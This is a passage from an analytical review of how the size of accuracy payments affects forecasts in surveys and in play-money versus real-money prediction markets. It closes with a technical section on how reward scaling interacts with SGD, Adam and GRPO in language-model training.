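The formula pays almost nothing for a large miss, so a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of high inflation has no reason to allow for it and does best by naming the most likely value. If many people fear a burst of high inflation but don't think it is the most likely outcome, the formula will lower their answers even if their beliefs and honesty stay the same.

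This effect probably explains only part of the result. It can't account for the more accurate answers about past inflation, where no formula applied. Nor does it explain why answers such as 50% were rarer when people had a stake, unless the people who gave them without one really thought inflation might be anywhere near that high. But because of this effect, the experiment changed two things at once. It gave participants a stake and indicated to some of them which of several honest numbers to report.

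The objection is more serious for another main finding of the study, that accuracy payments roughly tripled how much people learned from the Federal Reserve's projections. Drobot and colleagues measured learning by how far the final answer moved from the first one towards the projection. A score of 1 means that the final answer no longer depends on the first. In the follow-up survey, participants who saw no projection scored 0.910, because people give less extreme answers when they fill in ranges than when they type a number. Those who saw the projection scored 0.938 without an accuracy payment and 1.000 with one. The tripling comes from subtracting 0.910 from both scores, which leaves 0.028 and 0.090.

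Participants would score 1.000 if they exploited the improper formula, because a person who puts all her probability on the range containing the projection gives the same final answer whatever she said first. They would also score 1.000 if they sincerely accepted the projection, so the score doesn't show which happened. The ratio is also uncertain because the 0.028 is a small difference between surveys held six months apart. The answers people gave before seeing the projection are better evidence that a modest accuracy payment makes them more careful.

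### Surveys in which payment made less difference

Accuracy payments have not had the same effect on answers to every economic question. For *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, Roth and Wohlfart (2019) surveyed 1,124 full-time workers in the United States and asked them how likely the economy was to shrink in the last quarter of 2017. The workers' answers were more pessimistic and more varied than those of professional forecasters. According to the review by Drobot and colleagues, accuracy payments appear not to have affected beliefs about recessions in Roth and Wohlfart's research.

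Part of the difference may come from the form of the answer. A careless respondent can type 50% for inflation, which is about twenty times the true rate and will distort a group's average. The same answer looks reasonable as the chance of a recession, and no estimate of that chance can go above 100%. There are therefore fewer wild answers for payment to remove, but it could still improve individual forecasts without changing the group's average much.

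Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2019), in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, asked about 6,500 members of the public and 1,500 economic experts how unemployment and inflation would respond to imaginary events, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates or a jump in the price of oil. Imaginary events have no outcomes, so the researchers could not pay people for being right. According to Drobot and colleagues, participants could instead earn money for matching the experts' average answer.

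With this payment, people spent longer on their inflation forecasts, and those forecasts were closer to the experts'. Their unemployment forecasts did not change, and a test that pooled the two showed no overall difference.

Even the change for inflation is hard to interpret as greater honesty. In the interest rate scenario, the public expected inflation to rise by 0.17 percentage points on average, whereas the experts expected it to fall by 0.15. Someone who believes that higher interest rates push prices up, but suspects that economists disagree, earns more by guessing the economists' opinion than by reporting her own.

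Drobot and colleagues also review two other studies of payment. Armantier and others found that people's unpaid inflation forecasts agreed with their choices when investing real money, except among the less educated. So most people seem to have answered honestly without being paid for accuracy. Grewenig and others found that payment did not change what people said about their own earnings, which they already knew, but improved their estimates of public spending on schools, which they could look up. Both results fit the idea that when people have little reason to lie, modest payments affect how carefully they answer more than how honestly.

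### Professional forecasters and their reputations

A few dollars for accuracy should add little to the motivation of an economist who forecasts for a living. Unlike someone filling in a survey for $6, she has already done most of the research for her job, and employers or clients may judge her by her record. Drobot and colleagues cite Keane and Runkle's 1990 study of price forecasts as finding that a lack of payment did not affect professionals, but point out that professionals, unlike households, have reputations to protect.

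Concern for reputation gives forecasters a stake in their predictions, but it may not reward honesty as a proper scoring rule does. As the models of expert reputation discussed earlier show, a forecaster may gain by appearing confident or by standing out from the crowd. Party loyalty may also influence her forecasts, as it does the answers of survey respondents who cheer for their party. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) cites a study by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert which found that professional economists affiliated with the Republican Party predict higher growth when a Republican is president. Their growth forecasts are also less accurate at those times.

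So a professional reputation does not remove partisan bias. The finding doesn't show whether these economists believe their forecasts. A large enough payment for accuracy could reduce the bias if they knowingly raise their growth forecasts a little to please colleagues or clients, but it would probably have little effect if they sincerely think Republican policies are better for growth.

Crane and Strumpf contrast these economists with traders on Kalshi, a real-money exchange whose prices predict inflation and unemployment figures at least as well as the average of professional forecasts. They attribute the difference to financial stakes. But a market also differs from a survey in who takes part and how it combines their opinions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the money.

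### What expert panels can and cannot show

The average predictions of expert panels are often good even without large accuracy payments. In the survey by Andre and colleagues, the experts' average predictions were mostly close to estimates from economic research, even though a typical expert in the first round spent only about five minutes on the survey. Individual experts were less reliable. When told of an unexpected rise in interest rates, 72% predicted higher unemployment, 15% predicted lower unemployment and the rest expected no change.

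Professional forecasters can differ just as much on real events. For their experiment, Roth and Wohlfart took two forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll published by a branch of the Federal Reserve. One panelist gave a 35% chance that the economy would shrink in the last quarter of 2017, while another gave 5%. Both had access to the same official statistics. Roth and Wohlfart note that the panel's average has been good at predicting recessions one quarter ahead. Some members can still make large errors when the average is accurate.

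Experts as a group can also be badly wrong about questions outside their experience. Bloom and colleagues described their sales study to 53 people on the Social Science Prediction Platform, mostly economists and doctoral students, and asked them to predict the results. The panel's average predictions were as follows.

| Question | Experts' prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts within 10% of actual sales | 46.8% | 18.0% |
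| Average optimism | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Gain in success rate from opening the dashboard | 7.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Gain from a $400 reward | 5.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Gain from practice at forecasting | 10.9 points | −1.4 points |
| Gain from considering extreme scenarios | 9.3 points | −0.6 points |

The experts' predictions were most accurate for the effect of the reward, and the gap between prediction and result there could easily be due to chance. Of the four experiments, their predictions were least accurate for the one that gave owners practice at forecasting. Owners who practised on up to ten imaginary firms roughly halved their errors during the exercise, but forecast their own sales no better than anyone else. Bloom and colleagues think the panel relied on research about large companies, which often employ professional forecasters. If so, the experts lacked knowledge of small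 firms, and a bonus for accuracy might not have led them to find it in the time they were willing to give.

The scenario exercise came from research on superforecasters, the most accurate volunteers in a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project. That research found that good forecasters think through a wide range of outcomes before settling on a number. When Bloom and colleagues had ordinary business owners do this first, their forecasts did not improve. The habit may need more practice than one survey allows, or it may be common among people who would forecast well anyway.

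The success of a forecasting tournament or panel also doesn't show how much its rewards matter. The Good Judgment Project, the forecasting website Metaculus and the panels of the Forecasting Research Institute all attract people who like making predictions, and organisers can pick out the best of them by their past scores. Accurate forecasts from such a group show that its members can do well under their current rewards, but not whether they would do better for more money or worse for none. Finding that out would require randomising payment.

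Comparing one panel with another can't isolate the effect of reward size, because a panel that pays more may attract different members, ask easier questions or remind people more often to update their forecasts. An organiser could isolate it by randomly assigning members of the same panel to earn points, $10 or $1,000 under the same proper scoring rule. The organiser would have to pay each person for her own score, because a single prize for first place would tempt members to exaggerate, and the lottery that Witkowski and colleagues designed to prevent this would leave each member with only a small share of the incentive.

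Such a test would also need to be large. Bloom and colleagues paid out about $1.1 million across their whole sales study, but with 6,260 forecasts under randomised rewards, they could only narrow the benefit of a $400 payment to between about 1 and 6 extra successes per hundred forecasts.

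## Prediction markets with play money, small stakes and large stakes

Comparing stakes across prediction markets costs less than paying thousands of business owners. Exchanges publish their prices, and several often cover the same event. The sums at risk range from nothing on play-money sites to tens of millions of dollars for one trader betting on the 2024 US presidential election. However, traders choose their exchange, and exchanges choose their own questions and rules, which weakens these comparisons.

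### The same football games for real money and play money

In the autumn of 2003, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues recorded prices on two exchanges for 208 games of American professional football. TradeSports took real money, and its customers traded an average of $7,530 on each contract. NewsFutures gave new traders play money, topped up anyone who ran low, and attracted about 100 traders per game. Each exchange's forecast for a game was its last price before noon on game day, and the traders did not know that the prices were being recorded.

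The researchers also entered both sets of prices in the ProbabilityFootball contest, against 1,947 people. The table gives the results after 14 weeks. The mean absolute error is the average probability that a forecaster gave to the losing team. The Brier scores are calculated from the contest points. Someone who always said 50% would have had an error of 0.500 and a Brier score of 0.250.

| Measure | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) | Average of contestants' forecasts |
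|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.443 |
| Brier score | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| Contest rank | 12th | 11th | 39th |

None of the differences between the two exchanges was statistically significant, but how much that means depends on how large a difference could go undetected in 208 games. The paper gives a standard error of 0.016 for the difference in mean absolute error, which is calculated as if the exchanges had forecast different games. They forecast the same ones, so most of the luck cancels out. Their prices differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, which makes the typical gap √(3.4² + 2.8²) = 4.4 points. Dividing by √208 gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, or 0.003. The 95% confidence interval then runs from an advantage of about 0.003 for real money to one of about 0.009 for play money. The paper's other significance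 test, which randomly swaps the two exchanges' prices for each game, is consistent with this smaller standard error.

The same calculation for the Brier score rules out a difference between the exchanges of more than about 0.006 in either direction. The exchanges beat a forecaster who always said 50% by 0.031, so one could still have had nearly a fifth more skill than the other without the study detecting it. The study would probably have detected a gap as large as the one between the exchanges and the contestants' average.

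Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had a commercial interest in the result, but the scoring left little room for bias. A bigger problem is that bookmakers publish odds for every football game, and anyone on NewsFutures could also have checked TradeSports. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues argue that the gaps between the two markets' prices show that traders did not simply copy bookmakers, but a trader could start from the published odds, adjust them a little, and end up three points away. The researchers also acknowledge that football fans study the teams anyway and have little reason to misstate their views. The experiment therefore shows that play money can get people to put widely available knowledge into a price, but it provides much less evidence about whether play money would get anyone to find out something new.

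### Whose opinion counts most

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that the two markets were equally accurate because real money gave traders a stronger incentive to do research, while play money gave more influence to traders who had been accurate in the past. Some traders on NewsFutures, the play-money market, had built up as much as 20,000 times their starting allowance.

In a simple model that Crane and Strumpf use as a benchmark, the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each trader commits. Suppose ten traders who follow football closely think a team has an 80% chance of winning, and ten who don't follow it think the chance is 50%. If everyone commits the same amount, the price is 65 cents. If the informed group commits nine tenths of the money because of its past successes, the price is 77 cents. If the uninformed group commits nine tenths because it happens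 to be rich, the price is 53 cents.

Play money doesn't always weight traders' opinions better than real money does. Successful traders on real-money exchanges also gain influence as their accounts grow, and in Siemroth's model richer traders have more reason to do research. Players can also get rich in play money through reckless bets that happen to win. Because NewsFutures offered its prizes to the richest players, its traders had some of the same reasons to take risks as entrants in a contest with one prize. NewsFutures prices were slightly more spread out than TradeSports prices, with a standard deviation of 18.1 points compared with 17.4. This difference could be due to traders gambling for rank or to chance.

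The experiment measured only the combined effect of these two forces, so the markets could have been equally accurate because the forces cancelled out or because neither mattered much for football. To find out which, an exchange could give new play-money traders random starting balances. If accuracy fell, that would show that play-money markets forecast better when traders' wealth depends on their past accuracy.

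### Questions with no published odds

Real money may matter more when traders can't look up a bookmaker's odds. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) reported that it improved accuracy for events other than sports. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites this result alongside the football study. We'd expect this pattern if real money works mainly by rewarding traders for doing research, but it would also appear if the play-money markets on politics or business had fewer knowledgeable traders.

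Chen and colleagues studied play-money markets on Manifold. They compared 6,272 markets on outside events, such as elections and product launches, with 6,150 in which people asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The outside events happened 0.9 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, and the personal goals 4.4 points less often.

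The first figure is encouraging for play money, but it is an average, which can be nearly right even when individual prices are poor. The second shows what happens when most traders know very little. On a market's first day, traders lowered the prices of outside events towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but barely changed the prices of personal goals. Much of the later correction came from the person with the goal, whose orders accounted for 38% of the movement towards the eventual outcome. In markets on outside events, the orders of the people who opened them accounted for only 9%.

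Real money might have removed this optimism if traders were being kind to someone they liked, because their kindness could have lost them money. But traders who had interacted with the person before picked the winning side no more often than strangers did, so many of them may have had no useful information to add. In that case, a larger stake would help only by giving the person herself a stronger reason to trade. She also controls the outcome, though, so she could make money by betting against herself and missing her own deadline.

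### Twelve years of play money with small prizes

Hypermind, a play-money exchange that opened in 2014, has a longer record and deals mostly in elections and world politics. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and Hypermind doesn't top it up, so poor forecasters lose influence. The best traders share a few thousand euros a year in proportion to their play-money profits. Hypermind has paid out €72,000 on 1,141 markets, or about €63 a market, so its traders have a small financial stake but can't lose their own money.

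*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) compares these markets with the two largest real-money exchanges: Kalshi, which is American and regulated, and Polymarket, which is offshore and runs on cryptocurrency. The exchanges' scores come from an independent website that had selected markets with close counterparts elsewhere. The table gives the Brier score halfway through each market's life. The last column adjusts the real-money scores to match Hypermind's mix of topics.

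| Exchange | Markets | Brier score, own topics | Brier score, Hypermind's topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind (play money) | 1,141 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Polymarket (real money) | 259 | 0.165 | 0.155 |
| Kalshi (real money) | 183 | 0.199 | 0.151 |

Hypermind, the play-money exchange, had the best score, but its questions were different. The adjustment allows for its small number of sports markets, which were the hardest topic for both real-money exchanges. It can't allow for one exchange asking about closer elections than another, in different years and over different periods. It also relies on some very small groups of markets. Only about 13 of Kalshi's 183 markets concerned economics, but they determine 21% of its adjusted score. If they had scored no better than its election markets, the adjusted score would have been about 0.17.

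Hypermind's way of scoring races with several candidates also gave it an advantage. It treated each candidate as a separate yes-or-no question, and a long shot priced at 3% usually loses, which produces an excellent Brier score. This probably didn't decide the result, since Hypermind's markets with only two outcomes had an average Brier score of about 0.125 from opening to close.

Servan-Schreiber wrote this analysis for Hypermind and has argued for play money for more than twenty years, but he concludes from the Brier scores only that the three exchanges are probably in the same range. Their calibration was also similar, with average errors of 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. These results make it hard to believe that accurate prices require traders to risk large sums. They don't show whether Hypermind would be more accurate with real bets, or less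 accurate without its prizes.

### Two opposite rankings from one election

The 2024 American elections allow a comparison of real-money exchanges with different stake limits. PredictIt let each trader put at most $850 into a contract, while Kalshi and Polymarket set no comparable cap. Two analyses ranked the exchanges' accuracy in opposite orders.

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the campaign and counted how often each exchange predicted the outcome better than chance. In effect, a market was right if it gave the actual outcome better than even odds. Crane and Strumpf instead averaged the daily Brier scores for the presidential race over the final month. The table shows both sets of results.

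| Exchange | Limit per trader | Markets that beat chance | Average chance of a Trump win | Brier score, presidential race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt | $850 a contract | 93% | 53% | 0.219 |
| Kalshi | No comparable cap | 78% | 57% | 0.185 |
| Polymarket | No comparable cap | 67% | 60% | 0.166 |

The percentages in the third column come from different lists of questions. Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered niche markets, such as bets on the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), these markets were the least accurate.

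An exchange's accuracy depends partly on which questions it lists. Suppose two exchanges give identical prices for ten Senate races with clear favourites, and all ten favourites win. The second exchange also lists ten questions about the wording of speeches and gets five right. Its accuracy is then 75% and the first exchange's is 100%, although both forecast the Senate races equally well.

After Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Some of that lead may come from timing. In a later summary of their results, Clinton and Huang report PredictIt's 93% for the eve of the election, but the figures for the other two are averages over all active political markets. Forecasts made the night before an election should be more accurate than those made a month earlier.

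Counting correct calls also ignores confidence, so a price of 51 cents counts as much as one of 99. A Kalshi spokesman objected in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that calibration was the right test and that Kalshi did almost perfectly on it. But someone who gives the same answer to every question can pass that test too. Clinton replied that accuracy had not been the paper's main point. He was more concerned that exchanges priced the same contract differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated.

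### One winner, thirty daily scores

The scores in the table all depend on a single event, even though the Brier score takes account of confidence. Trump won, so the exchange that gave him the highest chance had to come first. Squaring the distance between each average price and 100% almost reproduces the published scores: 0.47² is 0.22 for PredictIt, 0.43² is 0.18 for Kalshi and 0.40² is 0.16 for Polymarket. If Harris had won with the same prices, PredictIt, which caps bets, would have come first with a score of about 0.28, compared with about 0.33 for Kalshi and 0.35 for Polymarket.

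Polymarket's average price was a better forecast than PredictIt's only if Trump's true chance of winning was above about 56%, the midpoint between the two averages. His victory is weak evidence that it was, and thirty days of scores don't make that evidence much stronger, because they all depend on the same election result.

Comparing several contests is a little more informative. PredictIt and Kalshi both had markets on Georgia and Wisconsin, two of the closest states. On the same days, PredictIt scored 0.193 and Kalshi 0.182. In the Arizona and Ohio Senate races, PredictIt scored 0.119 and Kalshi 0.117. PredictIt, the capped exchange, did worse both times, but by much less than in the national race. These contests weren't independent either, since a national swing towards one party moves many of them together.

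Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, criticise the average daily Brier score for another reason. A flawed model's forecasts can rise and fall predictably, and the score rewards the model if they happen to move towards the eventual winner. They prefer to test whether someone who believed a forecast could have made money by trading on it.

Crane and Strumpf ran a version of this test. Someone who believed PredictIt's prices and traded against Kalshi's would have lost 85 cents of every dollar on the presidential race. They would have lost 38 cents in Georgia and Wisconsin and gained 2 cents on the two Senate races.

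For the presidency, this test has the same weakness as the Brier score. PredictIt's price for Trump was usually below Kalshi's, so a trader who trusted PredictIt's price would have bought Harris contracts on Kalshi on most days and lost the money when she lost the election. Trading rules like this are more useful for comparing forecasts across many separate events.

Crane and Strumpf used anonymised trading records that Kalshi supplied, and they also thank PredictIt's operator for data. This calls for some care, mostly with their analysis of who traded, because other researchers can check the prices and election results used to calculate the accuracy scores.

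### How a betting cap could affect the price

A cap on stakes limits what a trader can earn by correcting a wrong price. Suppose a PredictIt contract that pays $1 if Trump wins costs 53 cents, and a trader believes his chance of winning is 57%. If the cap is $850, she can buy about 1,600 shares, with an expected gain of four cents on each, or $64 before fees. That may not be enough to pay for a day of studying polls. Without a cap, she could invest $85,000 for an expected gain of $6,400 before fees, if she could buy that many shares without moving the price.

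A trader can expect to earn much more by correcting a large error. If her research shows that a 50-cent contract has an 80% chance of paying out, she can expect a profit of $510 even with the $850 limit. The limit should therefore leave traders plenty of reason to correct large errors but little reason to correct small ones. The four-point gap between the average prices on PredictIt and Kalshi is about the size of error that might go uncorrected.

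A cap also makes the price more like a poll of traders, because no trader can have much more influence than another. Crane and Strumpf think this lets political loyalties affect the price. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%, a gap of 22 percentage points. For Kalshi in 2024, they estimated traders' politics from how their home areas voted. Among people who made ten trades or fewer, those from Republican areas put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republican candidates. There was no such gap among people who made more than 100 trades, who supplied 93% of the volume.

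The contrast between 22 points and 7 exaggerates the difference between the exchanges. Where a trader lives is a poor guide to their politics, since even a strongly Democratic area has some Republicans. When Crane and Strumpf looked only at places where one party won more than three quarters of the vote, the gap among Kalshi's occasional traders rose to between 31 and 37 points. So these traders may have been as partisan as those on PredictIt. The gap among the most active traders was still about zero in those places.

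It isn't clear that the size of their stakes made the active traders impartial. Four fifths of their volume came from people who held positions on both sides of a contract, often because they were offering prices to both buyers and sellers. These people can profit without having an opinion about the election. Active traders who bet mainly on one side still showed a partisan gap of about 5 points. An exchange without caps may produce less partisan prices because it allows more two-sided trading, even if large bets don't make bettors more objective.

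Real money can also lead traders to buy contracts they don't believe in. On PredictIt in 2016, people who had donated to Clinton bought more Trump shares than otherwise similar traders. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as insurance against the result the donors feared, like the homeowner who overstates the chance of a flood.

### When one trader is very rich

Removing the cap lets one person push the price away from what everyone else believes. DL News reported that a trader known as Théo had $42 million in bets on a Republican victory in 2024, spread over four Polymarket accounts. At one point he held more than 20% of the shares that would pay out if Trump won, while the largest holder of Harris shares had 7%. During the final month, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 percentage points higher than Kalshi's.

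Crane and Strumpf don't try to work out how much of that gap came from Théo's bets. This matters for the ranking because those 2.4 points are Polymarket's entire advantage over Kalshi in the presidential race. If Théo moved the price, his money improved Polymarket's score, but it would have damaged the score just as easily if Trump had lost. He had an enormous incentive to research carefully, but we can't tell from a single win whether he did or was merely bold.

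This is an extreme case of the wealth-weighting problem. Traders who thought Théo was wrong could have sold to him, and the more he overpaid, the more they stood to gain. If an exchange doesn't cap how much each trader can stake, the accuracy of its price depends on enough of these traders having enough money. A cap would have prevented anyone from openly buying on that scale, but it would also have prevented any single trader from correcting a large error.

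### Large exchanges with small bets

Most trades on Kalshi are small, even without a cap. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) analysed 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, leaving out those that attracted less than $1,000. The median transaction was $35, well under PredictIt's limit, and half of the contracts drew less than about $9,000 in total.

Kalshi's prices were informative and became more accurate as the closing date approached, but they overstated the chances of unlikely events. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Ignoring fees, that means a 5-cent contract paid out only about 2% of the time. Despite these large losses, the error adds less than 0.001 to the Brier score. Bürgi and colleagues note that earlier research found no such bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, despite their $500 limit. So allowing unlimited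 bets doesn't guarantee better prices, even when anyone could find the error in past data.

The total amount traded may matter more than the limit on each person, because it affects how much a well-informed trader can hope to win. Crane and Strumpf found some support for this in elections to the House of Representatives. Kalshi opened markets on 24 districts six days before the vote, and they attracted $236,000 in all, or about $10,000 each. These markets had a Brier score of 0.241, hardly better than forecasting 50% every time. FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecast elections from polls and other data, scored 0.192. Kalshi's markets on 19 Senate races attracted about $530,000 each and scored 0.090, compared with 0.094 for FiveThirtyEight.

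This comparison keeps the exchange and its rules the same, so it avoids several of the problems with comparing PredictIt and Polymarket. But the House markets were also newer, and people know less about most House races than about Senate races. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that the sample is too small to distinguish the effect of thin trading from a bad week. Good Authority reports that in Clinton and Huang's data, markets with more trading were not more accurate after adjusting for the type of event. A market probably needs some minimum amount of money for traders to profit from correcting the price, but these studies don't establish that minimum.

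### Small markets can copy large ones

Small exchanges may get some of their accuracy from large ones. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 presidential election to see where new information reached prices first. By their estimate, Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair accounted for nearly 85% of this price discovery. A PredictIt trader with $50 could do well by watching those two sites and buying whenever PredictIt's prices lagged behind theirs.

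If traders on a small-stakes exchange copy prices from larger ones, the exchange can still serve someone who only wants a good forecast, but it might become less accurate if the larger ones closed. The same concern applies to Hypermind's election markets and NewsFutures' football markets. Crane and Strumpf say they can't tell whether Kalshi's traders found information themselves or brought in prices from elsewhere, so they don't count the exchanges' agreement as independent confirmation.

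On 62 of the 65 days before the 2024 presidential election, according to Good Authority, the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract didn't add up to $1. If they cost 45 and 53 cents, a trader could buy both for 98 cents and receive a dollar unless someone else became president, which was unlikely. Gaps of a cent or two may survive because fees use up the profit, so their frequency is weak evidence about accuracy, but even billions of dollars in trading didn't remove every inconsistency.

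The Iowa Electronic Markets, the oldest small-stakes exchange, had no large rivals for much of its history. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a long-run study in which these markets came closer to the result than polls in 451 of 596 comparisons made more than 100 days before an election. This is good evidence that stakes of up to $500 can produce useful forecasts. But polls are rather easy to beat that far ahead, because they measure how people would vote at the time and don't predict how they will change their minds.

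The Iowa exchange did less well in 2024. In late September, *Iowa Electronic Markets* (2025) put the chance that the Democrat would receive more votes than the Republican at 85.7%, but Trump won more votes than Harris. Forecasts of 85.7% should be wrong about one time in seven, so this one election doesn't prove that small stakes fail or that large ones succeed.

### Separating the stake from everything else

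Nechepurenko lists Clinton and Huang's accuracy figures beside each exchange's betting limit. Among the exchanges with a reported figure, PredictIt had the tightest limit and was the most accurate. He adds that this doesn't prove that limits improve accuracy. PredictIt also charged high fees, offered fewer odd questions and attracted people with a strong interest in politics. Kalshi could offer election contracts only from October 4, a month before the vote, and Polymarket required cryptocurrency. Any of these differences could have affected the prices.

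Changing the stake can change who takes part. Crane and Strumpf matched 80 people who bet on the 1900 presidential election in New York to their census records. Of those with a recorded occupation, 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. Newspapers also reported bets made only for pride, in which the loser had to push a peanut up a hill or wheel the winner down Broadway in a wheelbarrow. The people who made those bets came largely from groups that were missing from the money markets. If the bankers forecast better than the people who bet for pride, we couldn't tell whether this was because they had more money at stake or because they knew more about the election.

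An exchange could separate the effect of stake size from the effect of who trades by randomly assigning different betting limits to similar contracts and letting the same traders bet on all of them. The contracts would have to concern events without published odds elsewhere, because traders could otherwise copy those odds. If the Brier scores of individual contracts have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.01 between two limits would take about 6,300 contracts under each. The comparisons of play money with real money all had far fewer contracts, but an exchange the size of Kalshi could easily list enough.

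## Theory: what the scale of the reward does in model training

Changing the size of the reward is much easier in model training than with people, because a developer can edit one line of code to multiply every reward by 100. Fairly simple mathematics predicts most of the effects.

Suppose the available news on the inflation question supports a probability of 70% and, for simplicity, that the model in training gives only two answers, 70% and 90%. If each answer's reward is minus its Brier score, the 70% answer earns 0.04 more on average. This is the same (q − p)² that an exaggerating economist loses for each dollar of k.

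### From a score to a change in the network

As described earlier, the model writes several answers to one question, and a program rewards each one according to the outcome. The program then updates the network in three steps:

1. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is that answer's advantage.
2. For each answer, it calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make that answer more likely. It multiplies the gradient by the advantage, so answers with negative advantages become less likely.
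3. It averages the results, multiplies them by a small number called the learning rate, and adds them to the parameters.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this procedure from the goal of maximising the average reward. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

If the developer multiplies every reward by c, every advantage also grows by a factor of c. Each way of answering earns c times as much on average, so the best one is still the best. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's shortfall from the best possible score into the loss from not finding the relevant evidence and the loss from misreporting what the evidence supports. These correspond closely to care and honesty, and c multiplies both, just as k multiplies both terms of the economist's payment.

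The scale of the reward changes the size of each update. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of saying 70%, controls which of the two answers the model gives, and the model starts out giving them equally often. With a learning rate of 1, the model needs about 2,700 average updates before it says 70% in 99% of its answers. With rewards ten times as large, it needs about 270. Raising the learning rate tenfold would have the same effect.

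Real updates depend on single outcomes, which makes large steps risky. Inflation reaches 4% seven times in ten, and the 90% answer then scores 0.08 better than the 70% answer. In the other three cases, the 70% answer scores 0.32 better. Most updates therefore go the wrong way, and training works only because the less frequent corrections are four times as large. Small steps let these updates average out. If the steps are very large, a few outcomes that favor the 90% answer can lead the model to give it almost every time, and the model then rarely produces a 70% answer for the program to compare. If the steps are very small, training may end before the model has changed much.

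*Do We Need Adam?* (2026) gives a rough idea of the range of reward scales that works. The paper tested several learning rates with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simple optimiser described above, on an eight-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The model reached similar final rewards at learning rates of 0.1 and 1, did worse at 0.01 and crashed at 10. With SGD, multiplying the advantages has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate, so a run at 0.1 could probably cope with advantages ten times as large, but not a hundred times.

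### What the Adam optimiser cancels

Most developers train language models with a different optimiser, Adam, or its close variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. The update is

learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every reward by c turns m into cm and √v into c√v, so c cancels unless √v is small enough for ε to matter.

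That can happen when rewards shrink, but not when they grow. In the mathematics runs, AdamW's stated learning rate was one millionth, but dividing by √v raised the effective rate to between 1 and 10 for most parameters. This implies that √v was typically 10 to 100 times as large as ε. If the developer divided every gradient by 100, ε would no longer be negligible, and most updates would shrink to between a half and a tenth of their former size.

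Other settings can also prevent c from cancelling. Many developers cap the size of each gradient before applying Adam, and larger rewards produce gradients that hit the cap more often. With some optimisers, c also changes the balance between the reward and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) gives this as a reason that rescaling the reward differs from changing the learning rate. The researchers, who trained robots, found that a small multiplier was important for stable training and settled on 0.05.

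Adam cancels a scaling factor only if it multiplies the whole objective. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains that when data sources have different factors, the program combines their gradients into one before Adam rescales it. Adam then changes the size of the combined gradient but not each source's share of it. The same reasoning applies to a reward with several parts, so Adam can make the overall scale of the reward almost irrelevant, but the relative weights of its parts still matter.

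Older reinforcement learning systems had a reputation for being sensitive to reward scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) investigated why published results were hard to reproduce. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020), their experiments showed that reward scale could have a large effect, and large, infrequent rewards made learning inefficient. A common remedy was to multiply rewards by a number such as 0.1.

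Many of those systems trained a network to predict future rewards, so multiplying the rewards also multiplied the numbers it had to predict. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that choosing the scale by hand is no easier than choosing the learning rate, and introduces Pop-Art, a method that learns a suitable scale from the data. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) adds that a good scale depends on how often rewards arrive and how heavily the program discounts later ones, as well as on the size of each reward. Forecasting is simpler, since each answer usually gets one reward, and a method that compares answers within a group doesn't need a network to predict rewards.

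### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a division to the calculation of the advantage. An answer with reward r now has the advantage

(r − group average) / group standard deviation.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction by c, so c cancels, as *ViRA* (2026) proves. In practice, programs add a tiny constant to the divisor, so the cancellation is not quite exact, but a developer who uses GRPO with a single reward can set its scale at 1 or 1,000 and get essentially the same training run.

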